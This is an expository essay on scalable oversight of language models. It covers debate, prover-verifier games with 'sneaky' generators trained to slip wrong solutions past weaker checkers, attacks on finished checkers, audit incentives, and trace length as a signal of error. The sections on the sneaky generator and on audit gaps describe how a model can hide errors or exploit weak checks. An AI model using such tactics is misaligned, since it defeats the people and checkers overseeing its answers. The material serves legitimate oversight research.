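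In theory, debate between ideal opponents lets a judge with limited time settle every question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover. The checker in an interactive proof relies on random questions and algebra, while the judge in a debate relies on an opponent who can find the error and on the dispute ending at a step the judge can assess. This last condition failed in the *Trust but Verify* experiments on expert-level questions, where the checking model could not tell sound arguments from flawed ones.

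The first condition can fail as well. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments that contain a flaw neither debater can locate. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the range of possible factors, up to the square root, into 1,000 parts and claims that each part contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. B can use a fast test to show that the number is composite, but the test does not reveal the factors, and no known method would let B find them on an ordinary computer. If B picks a part at random, it will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose.

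B could tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a valid argument, so the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart from that claim alone. In this example the judge could run the fast test too, but most long arguments have no such shortcut. B would have this difficulty however well A writes, and A may not know where the flaw is either.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the *prover*, still breaks the claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover can then pick a smaller claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator does well if the prover cannot find estimates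 that are wrong in a predictable direction.

In the example, an estimator who knows that the number is composite can give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover does not know where the factor is, so it cannot find a claim for which this estimate is predictably wrong. Together, the estimates imply one expected false claim, so the prover's conclusion is unsupported. The estimator can therefore defend the right answer without factoring the number.

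The same estimates would cause a problem if the number really were prime. Each claim would then be certain, so the prover could object only that 99.9% should have been 100%, and a difference that small is hard to establish in a debate. The guarantee therefore holds only if an honest prover can find a *stable* argument for a true claim, meaning one whose conclusion does not change when the estimates are slightly wrong. It does not cover a true claim whose only known argument is a long chain in which every step has to hold.

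## Can a model be trained to write answers that a weaker checker can judge?

A debate needs a second model each time someone checks an answer, but a *prover-verifier game* uses an opponent only during training. Developers train a generator to write solutions that a much weaker checker can judge, while an opposing generator tries to get wrong solutions past the same checker. Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) and tried it on small neural networks. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models and called their method *checkability training*.

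### One round of the game

Checkability training needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues used half of their problems to train the checker and the other half to train the generator. Each round has two phases:

1. The checker reads right and wrong solutions in equal numbers and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The generator, a much larger model, practises writing solutions in one of two roles, which its instructions specify. In the *helpful* role, it earns the most for right solutions that the checker scores highly. In the *sneaky* role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that the checker scores highly.

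The new solutions then join the checker's training data. Both models return to their original weights before each round, so only this data changes between rounds. A trick that worked in one round appears in the next as an example of a wrong solution, so the sneaky generator has to find another. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), training ends when the sneaky generator can no longer write wrong solutions that the checker accepts.

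In theory, the generator's reward must satisfy two conditions. Let v be the checker's score for a solution, between 0 and 1. Let q be 1 if the solution fits the role (right for the helpful role, wrong for the sneaky one) and 0 if it does not. The reward r(v, q) must satisfy

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any two scores v₁ and v₂,
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

A solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones get higher rewards. For example, the reward r = q(1 + v) has both properties.

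| Solution | Checker's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Right but unconvincing | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Wrong but convincing | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

If the reward were only v, a wrong solution would receive as much reward as an equally convincing right one, which is the weakness of training on approval.

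### From equilibrium to soundness

Kirchner and colleagues analyze a version of the game in which the checker commits to a scoring rule and the generator then responds as well as it can in both roles. A stable outcome of a game with a first mover is called a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. They prove that reaching such an equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness.

Suppose first that completeness and soundness hold. The helpful generator writes correct solutions that score 1, which earns it the highest possible reward. Every wrong solution scores 0, so the sneaky generator earns the same reward for any wrong solution, and it would earn even less for a correct one. The checker makes no errors. No player can gain by changing strategy, so the game is at an equilibrium.

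Suppose the game is at an equilibrium. The checker chooses first and could avoid any loss by judging every solution correctly, so it must have no loss. The sneaky generator's wrong solutions therefore score 0. Every other wrong solution must also score 0, because otherwise the sneaky generator would get a higher reward by switching to it. All wrong solutions thus score 0, which is soundness. The helpful generator must be writing right solutions, since any right solution gets it a higher reward than a wrong one. Those solutions must score 1, because otherwise the checker would have some loss.

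The proof relies on two generous assumptions. The generator can write any text, so the sneaky generator finds any wrong solution that would fool the checker. The checker can use any scoring rule, including a perfect one, so the theorem doesn't show that a small model could learn a sound rule.

### Why the checker has to commit first

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of a simpler game about yes-or-no questions. The generator sends one message and always argues for "yes", even when the correct answer is "no". The versions differ in which player commits first and in when the players see the question.

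| Who commits first | Does an equilibrium guarantee completeness and soundness? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The checker, before it sees the question | Yes | The generator's best response is to send valid proofs where they exist |
| Both at once, before they see the question | No | The checker may ignore all messages while the generator sends noise |
| The generator, before either sees the question | No | The generator does best by revealing nothing |
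| Anyone, if the checker sees the question before committing | No | The checker can adopt a fixed answer to that question and ignore the message |

When the generator commits first, the checker can adapt to whatever the messages reveal. Suppose "yes" is right half the time, and the generator's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the checker gives to "yes". If the messages reveal nothing, the checker gives "yes" 50% every time, and the penalty is 0.69. If they let the checker give 90% for half of the questions and 10% for the other half, the average penalty rises to 1.20. The generator therefore does best by hiding the truth, even when "yes" is right. This failure is known as pooling in signalling theory, and Anil and colleagues call it "flood-the-zone", after a disinformation tactic.

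If the generator and the checker choose their strategies at the same time, they can reach a good outcome, but they can also end up in the babbling equilibrium of cheap-talk games, where messages carry no information and neither player gains by being the only one to take them seriously. Kirchner and colleagues approximate a game in which the checker commits first by training the checker at the start of each round and keeping it fixed while they train the generator against it.

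### The experiment on grade-school mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues tested checkability training on grade-school word problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. For comparison, they trained a generator solely to get the right answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each question in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still right.

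The researchers measured legibility by asking 75 contractors to judge each solution within 45 seconds, without a calculator or scratch paper. Excluding four contractors who did no better than chance left nearly 16,000 verdicts. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the generator trained only for correctness as on solutions from less heavily trained models. Legibility declined most on problems that the generator could not solve reliably, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

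Checkability training avoided this loss. Over the rounds, the helpful generator solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, it solved substantially more problems than the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and people could judge its solutions about as well as the starting model's. The training used no human verdicts, so what the generator learned from a small model's scores had carried over to human readers.

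The reward that worked best in practice broke the theorem's first condition. The researchers compared several solutions to the same problem and gave −1 to any that scored below the group's average. In the helpful role, the generator could lose 1 for a right but unconvincing solution and only 0.2 for a wrong one that scored slightly above average. A reward closer to the theorem worked less well. With it, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, and a very small model could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the checker learned to recognize these styles instead of looking for errors. With the better reward, the small model could also tell the solutions apart easily at first, but by the last round its AUROC was close to 0.5, which is chance level.

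The method also needs an answer key for every training problem, but developers would most like legible solutions to problems whose answers they don't know. Kirchner and colleagues trained on only one collection of problems, so they could not test whether legibility carries over to other kinds of problems.

### What the sneaky generator learned

OpenAI gives examples of the sneaky generator's solutions to a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is therefore 45. In the first round, the generator correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In the third round, all of its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied 3 by 5 instead of by Aliya's age, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader who checks only the calculations would catch the first error and miss the second.

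GPT-4's ratings of short passages from these solutions similarly show that the errors became confined to smaller parts of the text. The average passage was rated increasingly valid over the rounds, while the worst passage in each solution still scored very low.

It is less clear whether people also found the later errors harder to catch. Kirchner and colleagues report that people's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors had one minute per solution. The contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so the researchers suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. The paper's abstract mentions the decline without this caveat. The main study left out the sneaky generator and used only wrong solutions that the helpful generator, the starting model and the generator trained only for correctness had produced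 by mistake. It is therefore good evidence that people can judge solutions from a helpful generator, but it doesn't show how well they can judge solutions from one trained to fool a checker.

The helpful and sneaky generators were also a single network given different instructions, so releasing the helpful one would mean releasing a model that had been trained to deceive. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) warn in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that this kind of training could produce models that manipulate people. However, the sneaky solutions may be useful for training models to find errors.

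### How large the checker should be

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with checkers of different sizes, measured by the computation used in their initial training.

| Checker's computation relative to the generator's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, a weak generator and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Similar, stable training across the range |
| Equal | An accurate generator, but poor legibility and a checker that did not become more robust |

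With the smallest checker, one solution to the problem about Shawna's father repeated stock phrases about defining useful concepts and ended with a total of 385 dollars. The researchers suggest that a checker this weak may be unable to verify solutions at all, so its scores give the generator no useful guidance. For the largest checker, they think a sneaky generator of the same size and type can more easily predict the checker's mistakes.

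The researchers also caution that poor settings may have caused both failures. Each round's checker learns from a mixture of older and newer solutions, and they tuned this mixture only for a checker a thousandth of the generator's size. The main study with people also used only that size. The flawed pilot suggested that people found solutions hard to judge when the checker was as large as the generator. The experiment therefore shows that a checker with a thousandth of the generator's computation can work on easy mathematics, but it doesn't establish the best ratio for other models or subjects.

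### The accuracy cost of legibility

Checkability training reduced the generator's accuracy somewhat, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. According to Kim and Lee, the generator solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only for correctness. OpenAI says the game achieved half of the improvement that came from training for correctness alone.

The size of this loss depends partly on the experiment's design. The generator had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so pressure to explain clearly limited how it could reason. Its accuracy in the helpful role also fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the helpful and sneaky roles shared weights. The researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but easier to read, but they knew of no principled way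 to choose when to stop.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for a similar trade-off in 12 open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They gave a much weaker model longer and longer opening portions of this reasoning and measured how often it reached the right answer. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to help the weaker model less (correlation −0.39).

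The pattern had large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped, while Kimi K2 Thinking was among the four most accurate and ranked first. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between overall accuracy and helpfulness is only about −0.17. The helpfulness measure uses only reasoning that led to right answers. In mathematics and logic, it gave some indication of how well weak models could verify a solution, but it does not directly measure whether they would catch a wrong one.

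### A separate translator

Kim and Lee first train a *solver* to reach correct answers and then leave it unchanged. A separate model, the *translator*, learns to rewrite the solver's solutions for a weak checker without changing the answers. A sneaky version of the translator sees the correct answer and argues for a different one. Kim and Lee prove that at a checker-first equilibrium of this *decoupled* game, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and completeness and soundness hold.

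They tested the method on 1,024 grade-school problems, with Llama 2 7B as the solver and translator and Qwen2 1.5B as the checker.

| Model | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator preserved the solver's accuracy largely because its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which it did 99.8% of the time. This accuracy is therefore not evidence that the rewritten solutions are easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test them on people.

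The 35-point advantage over the ordinary game is probably overstated. Kim and Lee used different models, changed the training algorithm, and showed the sneaky generator the correct answer. They also had the generator write its proof without reasoning first, whereas the translator had the solver's full reasoning to work from. They say this lack of prior reasoning may be another main cause of the generator's low accuracy.

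One rewritten solution also raises doubts about legibility, because shortening it removed the one step that would have distinguished the right answer from the wrong one. The problem was to find the total number of books borrowed if people borrowed 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The correct answer is 168. By the eighth round, the helpful translator gave yesterday's 42, calculated today's 126, and then wrote "168" without showing the addition. The sneaky translator showed the same two steps and answered 126.

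### When the solver is wrong

The translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In the theorem, it is rewarded more for a convincing rewrite whether or not the answer is right, so when the solver is wrong, both translators are rewarded for getting a wrong answer accepted. This does no harm at an exact equilibrium, where the checker rejects every wrong answer.

The checker is imperfect during training, so Kim and Lee changed the reward. They compare four rewrites of the same solution at a time. A rewrite that scores above the group's average earns its normalized score if the solver is right and loses that amount if the solver is wrong. A rewrite that scores below average loses 2 in either case.

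| Checker's score, relative to the group | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |

Training makes a rewrite more likely if its reward is above the average for its group. When the solver is wrong, that average is −1.45 here. The most convincing rewrite of the wrong answer gets −1.34, so training still makes it slightly more likely, and makes the two unconvincing rewrites less likely. The change in sign weakens the incentive to make wrong answers convincing but does not remove it, because the flat penalty for low scores is larger. A smaller flat penalty when the solver is wrong might fix this.

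### Attacks that nobody has tried

Soundness in these theorems covers every possible wrong solution, while an experiment can try only some of them. Kirchner and colleagues trained new generators solely to fool finished checkers, using three different rewards. The attacks needed more training steps against checkers from later rounds. When the checker had a hundredth of the generator's computation, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against checkers from after the initial round. A checker with a thousandth of the generator's computation was still vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth round.

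Fooling the checker became harder in these tests, but successful attacks may still exist. The researchers did not try several common methods, such as using the checker's weights to search for text that raises its score. They describe their tests as far from complete.

Anil and colleagues ran a stricter test on a toy problem, in which the checker had to tell whether a small picture contained a blue plus sign. It could look at only part of the picture, and the generator suggested where to look. After training, the researchers fixed the checker and used an optimizer to search for the most convincing messages. The checker rejected 99% of false claims and accepted all true ones. A checker trained with a cooperative generator accepted every false claim. (The paper's tables label the rejection rates as precision, but a checker that accepts every true claim can't have zero precision, so they must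 be the share of false claims rejected.) A message in this game is only a location in a small picture, while written solutions vary in far more ways, so a search would cover a much smaller share of them.

Hammond and Adam-Day show that the equivalence in Anil and colleagues' game can fail if the players may use strategies that the original theorem excluded. They restore it by scoring the players on their worst question instead of their average. A checker that always fails on one question in 10,000 has an average error of only 0.0001, but its worst-case error is 1. Ordinary training minimizes average error, so it may do little to correct such a failure.

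The researchers also tried several games on programs, half of which contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o was the generator and GPT-4o mini was the checker, which could ask questions in some games. Compared with a checker trained alone, the best games raised the checker's accuracy by around 11% and reduced the share of programs it misjudged in all ten attempts, a rough measure of worst-case failure. Part of the accuracy gain may reflect a weak baseline, because the checker trained alone improved considerably after the researchers changed its training method.

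*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes explicit that a guarantee against every model requires a known limit on how often each check passes a false claim. Some mathematical checks have such a limit. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large grids of numbers, A and B, gives a third grid, C. The checker can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare C × r with A × (B × r), which takes much less work than the full multiplication. A wrong C passes at most half the time, whatever the model does, so five independent checks reduce the chance of accepting it to at most about 3%.

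People make mistakes when they check answers, so each extra check adds a chance of rejecting a right answer. If a person does each check correctly 98% of the time, a right answer passes five checks about 90% of the time, but ten checks only 82% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate which numbers of checks keep the rates of rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones below chosen limits.

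Nobody knows an upper limit on how often a checker that has learned from examples will accept wrong answers. In two stress tests by Zhang and colleagues, a generator deliberately defended wrong answers to a weaker model, which accepted 6.1% of them in one test and 9.1% in the other. Those rates apply only to the two strategies tested, and another strategy could succeed more often.

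## When does the cost of a message make it believable?

Even a checker that can be fooled may learn something from a message that is worth sending only when the answer is right. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence used this idea to explain why employers might value a degree even if it taught nothing useful. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but if able people find studying easier, the higher salary that comes with a degree may be worth the effort only for them. Employers can then infer ability from the degree.

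The same reasoning applies to an answer. Let R be what the generator gains when the checker accepts, and suppose that the checker accepts whenever a certain message comes with the answer. The message separates right answers from wrong ones if

cost when right < R < cost when wrong.

The table gives four examples with a reward of 1.

| Cost when right | Cost when wrong | Who sends the message | Result |
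|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | Only generators with right answers | Separating |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Everyone | Pooling |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Everyone | Pooling |
| 2 | 3 | Nobody | Pooling |

A high cost alone therefore doesn't make a message informative. In the third row, a generator with a right answer gives up almost the whole reward, yet the checker learns nothing. The message is informative only if its cost is higher for wrong answers than for right ones and the reward lies between the two costs.

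A checker can sometimes make a message believable by asking for a longer one. Suppose the reward is 1 and each page costs a generator 0.2 if its answer is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. Four pages then cost 0.8 or 1.2, so they are worth writing only if the answer is right. But a generator with a right answer has to spend at least 0.67, because anything under 3.33 pages is also worth writing for a wrong answer. If the costs per page are 0.2 and 2 instead, half a page is enough, and it costs a generator with a right answer 0.1. In general, the minimum share of the reward that a generator with a right answer must spend is the cost per page when right divided by the cost per page when wrong.

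*How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) proves a similar result for a continuous range of abilities. In its main case, senders use up a share β/(β + σ) of what recognition is worth to them, where β measures how steeply the reward rises with perceived ability and σ measures how steeply the cost falls with actual ability. In the usual textbook example both are 1, so senders lose half of the benefit. If σ is 2 instead, they lose a third. Making the signal harder for everyone does not change the share, because senders send less of it.

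### Costs for a language model

When a language model writes a long answer, somebody else pays for the computation. The cost of a message can help show that an answer is correct only if it makes the model less likely to send that message with a wrong answer than with a right one.

Using a lot of computation doesn't by itself show that an answer is correct. A model could solve a puzzle that takes an hour and attach the solution to its answer. This would prove that somebody had done an hour of computation, but the puzzle takes an hour whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

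The search for a convincing wrong answer is a better candidate for such a cost. Suppose a checker accepts one in 1,000 of a generator's wrong solutions. With 100 attempts, the generator gets one accepted about 10% of the time, and with 10,000 it almost always succeeds. The training steps needed to fool Kirchner and colleagues' checkers are a cost of this kind. This cost protects the checker only while it exceeds the value of getting a wrong answer accepted, and it is falling as computation gets cheaper.

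Training might also make a model reluctant to state falsehoods, which would add a cost only to false claims. The reluctance has to be strong enough, because if acceptance is worth 1 and a lie costs 0.1, the model still gains by lying. Weak reluctance matters mainly when the sender is otherwise indifferent between its messages. Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, studies senders whose main payoff doesn't depend on the truth but who slightly dislike lying or care slightly about the receiver. When there are only two possible states of the world, either motive can stabilize communication that would otherwise break down. With more states this sometimes fails, and concern for the receiver can even prevent communication. In one example, a salesperson can persuade customers only by exposing them to a costly mistake, which a salesperson who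 cares about them is unwilling to do.

### Audits and penalties

A penalty after an audit can create the difference in cost. Let D be the probability that an audit exposes a wrong answer, P the penalty and G the gain from acceptance. A generator that knows its answer is wrong gains nothing by presenting it as right if

D × P ≥ G.

Suppose a company audits 5% of answers and each audit catches 80% of errors. D is then 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so for a gain of 1 the penalty has to be at least 25. If auditors also wrongly reject 4% of the correct answers they check, the expected penalty at that minimum is 0.05 × 0.04 × 25 = 0.05 for a correct answer and 0.04 × 25 = 1 for a wrong one. These are the two costs in Spence's condition. Auditing half of all answers would lower the minimum penalty to 2.5 but leave both costs unchanged, because only a more accurate audit increases the ratio between them.

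Deterring a generator from claiming certainty takes a larger penalty when it is unsure than when it knows its answer is wrong. If its answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty for claiming certainty is (1 − p) × D × P, ignoring mistaken audits. When D × P is 1, the penalty is just large enough to deter known errors, but the expected penalty is below the gain of 1 for any p above zero, so it does not deter a guess with a 10% chance of being right. When D × P is 5, claiming certainty is worthwhile only if p is above 80%. No penalty helps if the generator cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones at all.

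All of this assumes that the penalty affects the generator's behaviour. That behaviour comes mainly from training, so a fine the developer pays after release has no effect until the developer retrains or withdraws the model. A model may also respond to a penalty described in its instructions, which may be why the sender in MixTalk invented fewer facts when the receiver could check them.

Rare penalties are a problem in training even if they are large. With D at 0.04, there is a 44% chance that 20 false claims in a row all escape detection, and each then earns the full reward. The average detection rate can also be misleading. Suppose half the errors are in mathematics, where auditors catch 8% of them, and half are in history, where auditors catch none. The average is 4%, but false claims about history always earn the full reward, and a model that can tell the subjects apart could learn to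 be careful only in mathematics.

### Job proposals before and after language models

Language models have already weakened one signal that depended on the effort of writing. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies written proposals on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short text. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the website added its own tool for generating proposals in April 2023.

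A language model graded the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they addressed the particular job. The researchers lowered the grade if a worker had copied the text from another application. They also measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT was released.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
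| Average grade, all proposals | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Average grade, written with the website's tool | – | 11.88 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a typical rise in grade | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | About 0 |

The "typical rise" is one standard deviation. Before ChatGPT, a given worker tended to get higher grades on applications that took longer, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. With the website's tool, applications that took longer got lower grades on average. The time spent still predicted good work, but employers could no longer infer that time from the text.

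The standard deviation of the proposals' grades rose from 2.96 to 4.63, so the proposals had not become identical. Messages can differ in many ways and still have a likelihood ratio near 1, as long as the differences are unrelated to what the reader wants to know.

This comparison covers two periods, and language models were not the only change between them. For example, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. But Galdin and Silbert also found that the average grade of the same workers rose sharply when the website introduced its tool. According to Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, another 2025 study of the same website, by Cui, Dias and Ye, found that the link between the quality of a cover letter and getting a reply fell by half after an AI writing tool arrived. Employers gave more weight to work histories instead.

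To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert fitted a version of Spence's model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated hiring without the written signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they could not easily make up for the lost signal by charging less. Reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

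These figures come from a simulation of what would happen if written proposals became worthless. In the actual data, employers still paid about 58% as much for a better proposal as before, so the effect on hiring by 2024 was probably smaller. The researchers could not observe workers' ability directly, so they inferred it from the time workers spent on applications and the prices they asked.

### Which signals survive cheap writing?

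Lowering the cost of writing can raise the cost of honest signalling. Suppose AI reduces the cost of a page from 0.2 to 0.1 for an able applicant and from 2 to 0.15 for a less able one. To deter imitation, the able applicant used to have to write half a page, at a total cost of 0.1, and now has to write 6.67 pages, at a total cost of 0.67.

Cetemen and Ozdenoren find this effect in a model where workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Employers can still work out everyone's ability, but less able workers raise the standard by buying AI output. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able workers buy nothing and work harder than before. The signal fails more completely when workers can also sell their own output and AI is abundant, because their submissions then no longer depend on how hard they work.

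In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari 2026), applicants can send two signals, a written application and harder evidence such as a supervised work trial. AI lowers the cost of writing for everyone and narrows the cost difference between more and less able applicants. Over some range of quality, a less able applicant with AI can even write a better application at lower cost than an able one working alone. A slightly better application then doesn't prove ability, and if a much better one costs more than being recognized as able is worth, both groups may send the same application.

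Able applicants can stand out at the lowest cost by using the supervised trial first and relying on writing only when the trial is too short to deter imitation. This follows from Vaccari's assumption that ability gives a larger cost advantage in the trial than in writing. Longer trials do not always give the employer more information. If employers require them, the company selling the AI tool may switch from serving able applicants to less able ones, and the two groups can become harder to tell apart.

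Both papers are theoretical, but their reasoning also applies to language models' answers. A model needs about as much computation to write a neatly formatted, full-length derivation for a wrong answer as for a right one. Evidence such as a formal proof or the factors of a number remains useful, because making text easier to write doesn't make a false version of that evidence any easier to produce.

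### Does longer reasoning mean a wrong answer?

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning, or *trace*, before answering. Traces that end in wrong answers tend to be longer. *U-Space* (2026) reports that, on four sets of questions, the median trace with a wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median trace with a right one, although the lengths of the two groups overlapped substantially.

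Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested six reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5, on ten sets of questions. On average, ranking answers from the shortest reasoning trace to the longest separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as ranking them by the models' stated confidence. Adding the two measures together usually worked better than either alone.

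Part of this separation could come from differences in question difficulty, as with any ranking pooled over many questions. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, removed this effect by having a small model attempt each mathematics problem 16 times and comparing only attempts at the same problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared answers across problems for eight open models.

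| Study | What the ranking compares | AUROC of trace length |
|---|---|---|
| Devic and colleagues, one 32-billion-parameter model | Different questions, ten collections | 0.616 to 0.810 |
| Althoubi | Different open-ended mathematics problems | 0.757 to 0.965 |
| Althoubi | Different multiple-choice questions | 0.521 to 0.798 |
| Mallappa | Attempts at the same problem | 0.715 (competition), 0.636 (grade school) |

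Problem difficulty probably accounts for much of the highest values, but trace length still separates right from wrong answers to the same problem. Mallappa's result for competition problems rests on only 31 problems, because the others did not have both right and wrong answers. Length was also of little practical use there, since keeping only the shorter traces before taking a majority vote did not reliably improve accuracy.

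The studies disagree about whether this signal comes from training models to reason. Devic and colleagues found that length was a poor guide to correctness for the original Qwen2.5 models and became useful after reasoning training. In Althoubi's data, length worked equally well with and without such training on one set of competition problems, and it worked best for Gemma 3 27B, which had no such training. Althoubi's explanation is that multiple-choice questions leave little room for length to vary, while mathematics problems differ widely in how much work they need.

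Length is also less reliable on unfamiliar questions. For all eight of Althoubi's models, its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on other question sets than on the original competition problems. *SELFDOUBT* also describes trace length as inconsistent across models.

Hesitation is one likely reason for the link. A model that has not settled on an answer may write "wait" or "maybe" and try another approach, which makes the trace longer. In Devic and colleagues' data, the number of such words was closely correlated with length. Althoubi found that, for one model, counting these words predicted wrong answers no better than chance once length was taken into account. But *Know When to Stop* (2026) compared traces of similar length and found that the wrong ones still contained more recalculations and contradictions, so hesitation may add a little information beyond length.

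A quirk of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, could also have created the link. GRPO divides the reward or penalty for an answer by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per word. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a corrected version. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with the original and to 0.591 with the corrected version, so the quirk does not explain the rise. The rise was small in both cases.

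### What happens when training rewards length

Trace length is a by-product of how the model works through a problem. It is not a costly signal in Spence's sense, because the model does not choose a length to convince the checker. It can still be informative as long as nothing rewards the model for changing it.

A short trace would work badly as a deliberate signal that an answer is right. A model that needs a long calculation to get the right answer may lose that answer by stopping early, while a model that is going to be wrong anyway loses nothing. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and a bonus of 0.2 for any short trace.

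| Problem | Chance of being right, long trace | Chance of being right, short trace | Expected reward, long | Expected reward, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard but solvable | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Hopeless | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The model earns the most reward with a long trace on the problem it can solve and a short one on the problem it can't, so a checker who had learned to trust short traces would prefer the wrong answers. Giving the bonus only for right answers reduces the reward for a short trace on the hopeless problem from 0.25 to 0.06, so there is much less pressure to cut hopeless attempts short.

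*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared these two kinds of reward on a small model. Rewarding brevity in all answers gave short wrong answers and long right ones similar rewards. Rewarding brevity only in right answers led to higher accuracy and shorter output.

Developers already train models to control the length of their traces because shorter traces take less compute. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes three widely used methods. ThinkPrune cuts off every trace at a fixed limit during training. L1 gives the model a target length and penalizes any deviation from it. A third method rewards right answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts. If a model always met its target length exactly, right and wrong answers would have traces of the same length, and a checker could not use length to tell them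 apart.

Training on length can also strengthen the signal by accident. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B for short reasoning. The traces first became shorter without a loss of accuracy, but their average length later rose, mostly because wrong answers were getting longer. Rewarding long reasoning instead tended to add repetitive text. A checker who uses length as a warning therefore has to recheck what it indicates after each round of training, since a 5,000-word trace that would have suggested doubt in the old model may just be repetitive in the new one.

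## How well does a model judge its own answers?

A checker who can't learn much from the length of a trace can ask the model whether its answer is correct, which is called *self-verification*. This needs no second model, so it takes little extra compute to choose between several attempts or decide when a model should decline to answer.

When one model plays both parts, the conflict of interest that makes bare claims uninformative need not arise. A fresh copy of the model gains nothing by accepting an answer, unless its training or the wording of the request rewards it for doing so. The difficulty is that the copy may add nothing the generator lacked. It has the same weights, so it has learned the same facts and the same misconceptions. A second look can still add four things:

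- More computation. A model that made a slip in one calculation may not repeat it in another.
- A finished answer to test. The model can substitute a proposed solution into an equation, which it could not do before it had a solution.
- Alternatives to compare. If two attempts part ways at one step, the checker knows where to look.
- A tool. Running a program or searching a document can bring in information that the weights do not contain.

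Of these, only a tool can supply a fact that the model never learned. The others help it use what it already has.

### When is checking easier than answering?

A problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, asks how many triples of non-negative integers a, b and c add up to 300 and satisfy

a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000.

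One solution is a = b = c = 100, and a solver who finds no other will answer 1. A checker can refute that answer with one more solution, such as 100, 99 and 101. Reaching the right answer, 601, requires showing that the conditions hold exactly when the numbers add up to 300 and at least one of them is 100. Refuting the answer 1 is therefore much easier than solving the problem, but confirming 601 takes about as much work as solving it.

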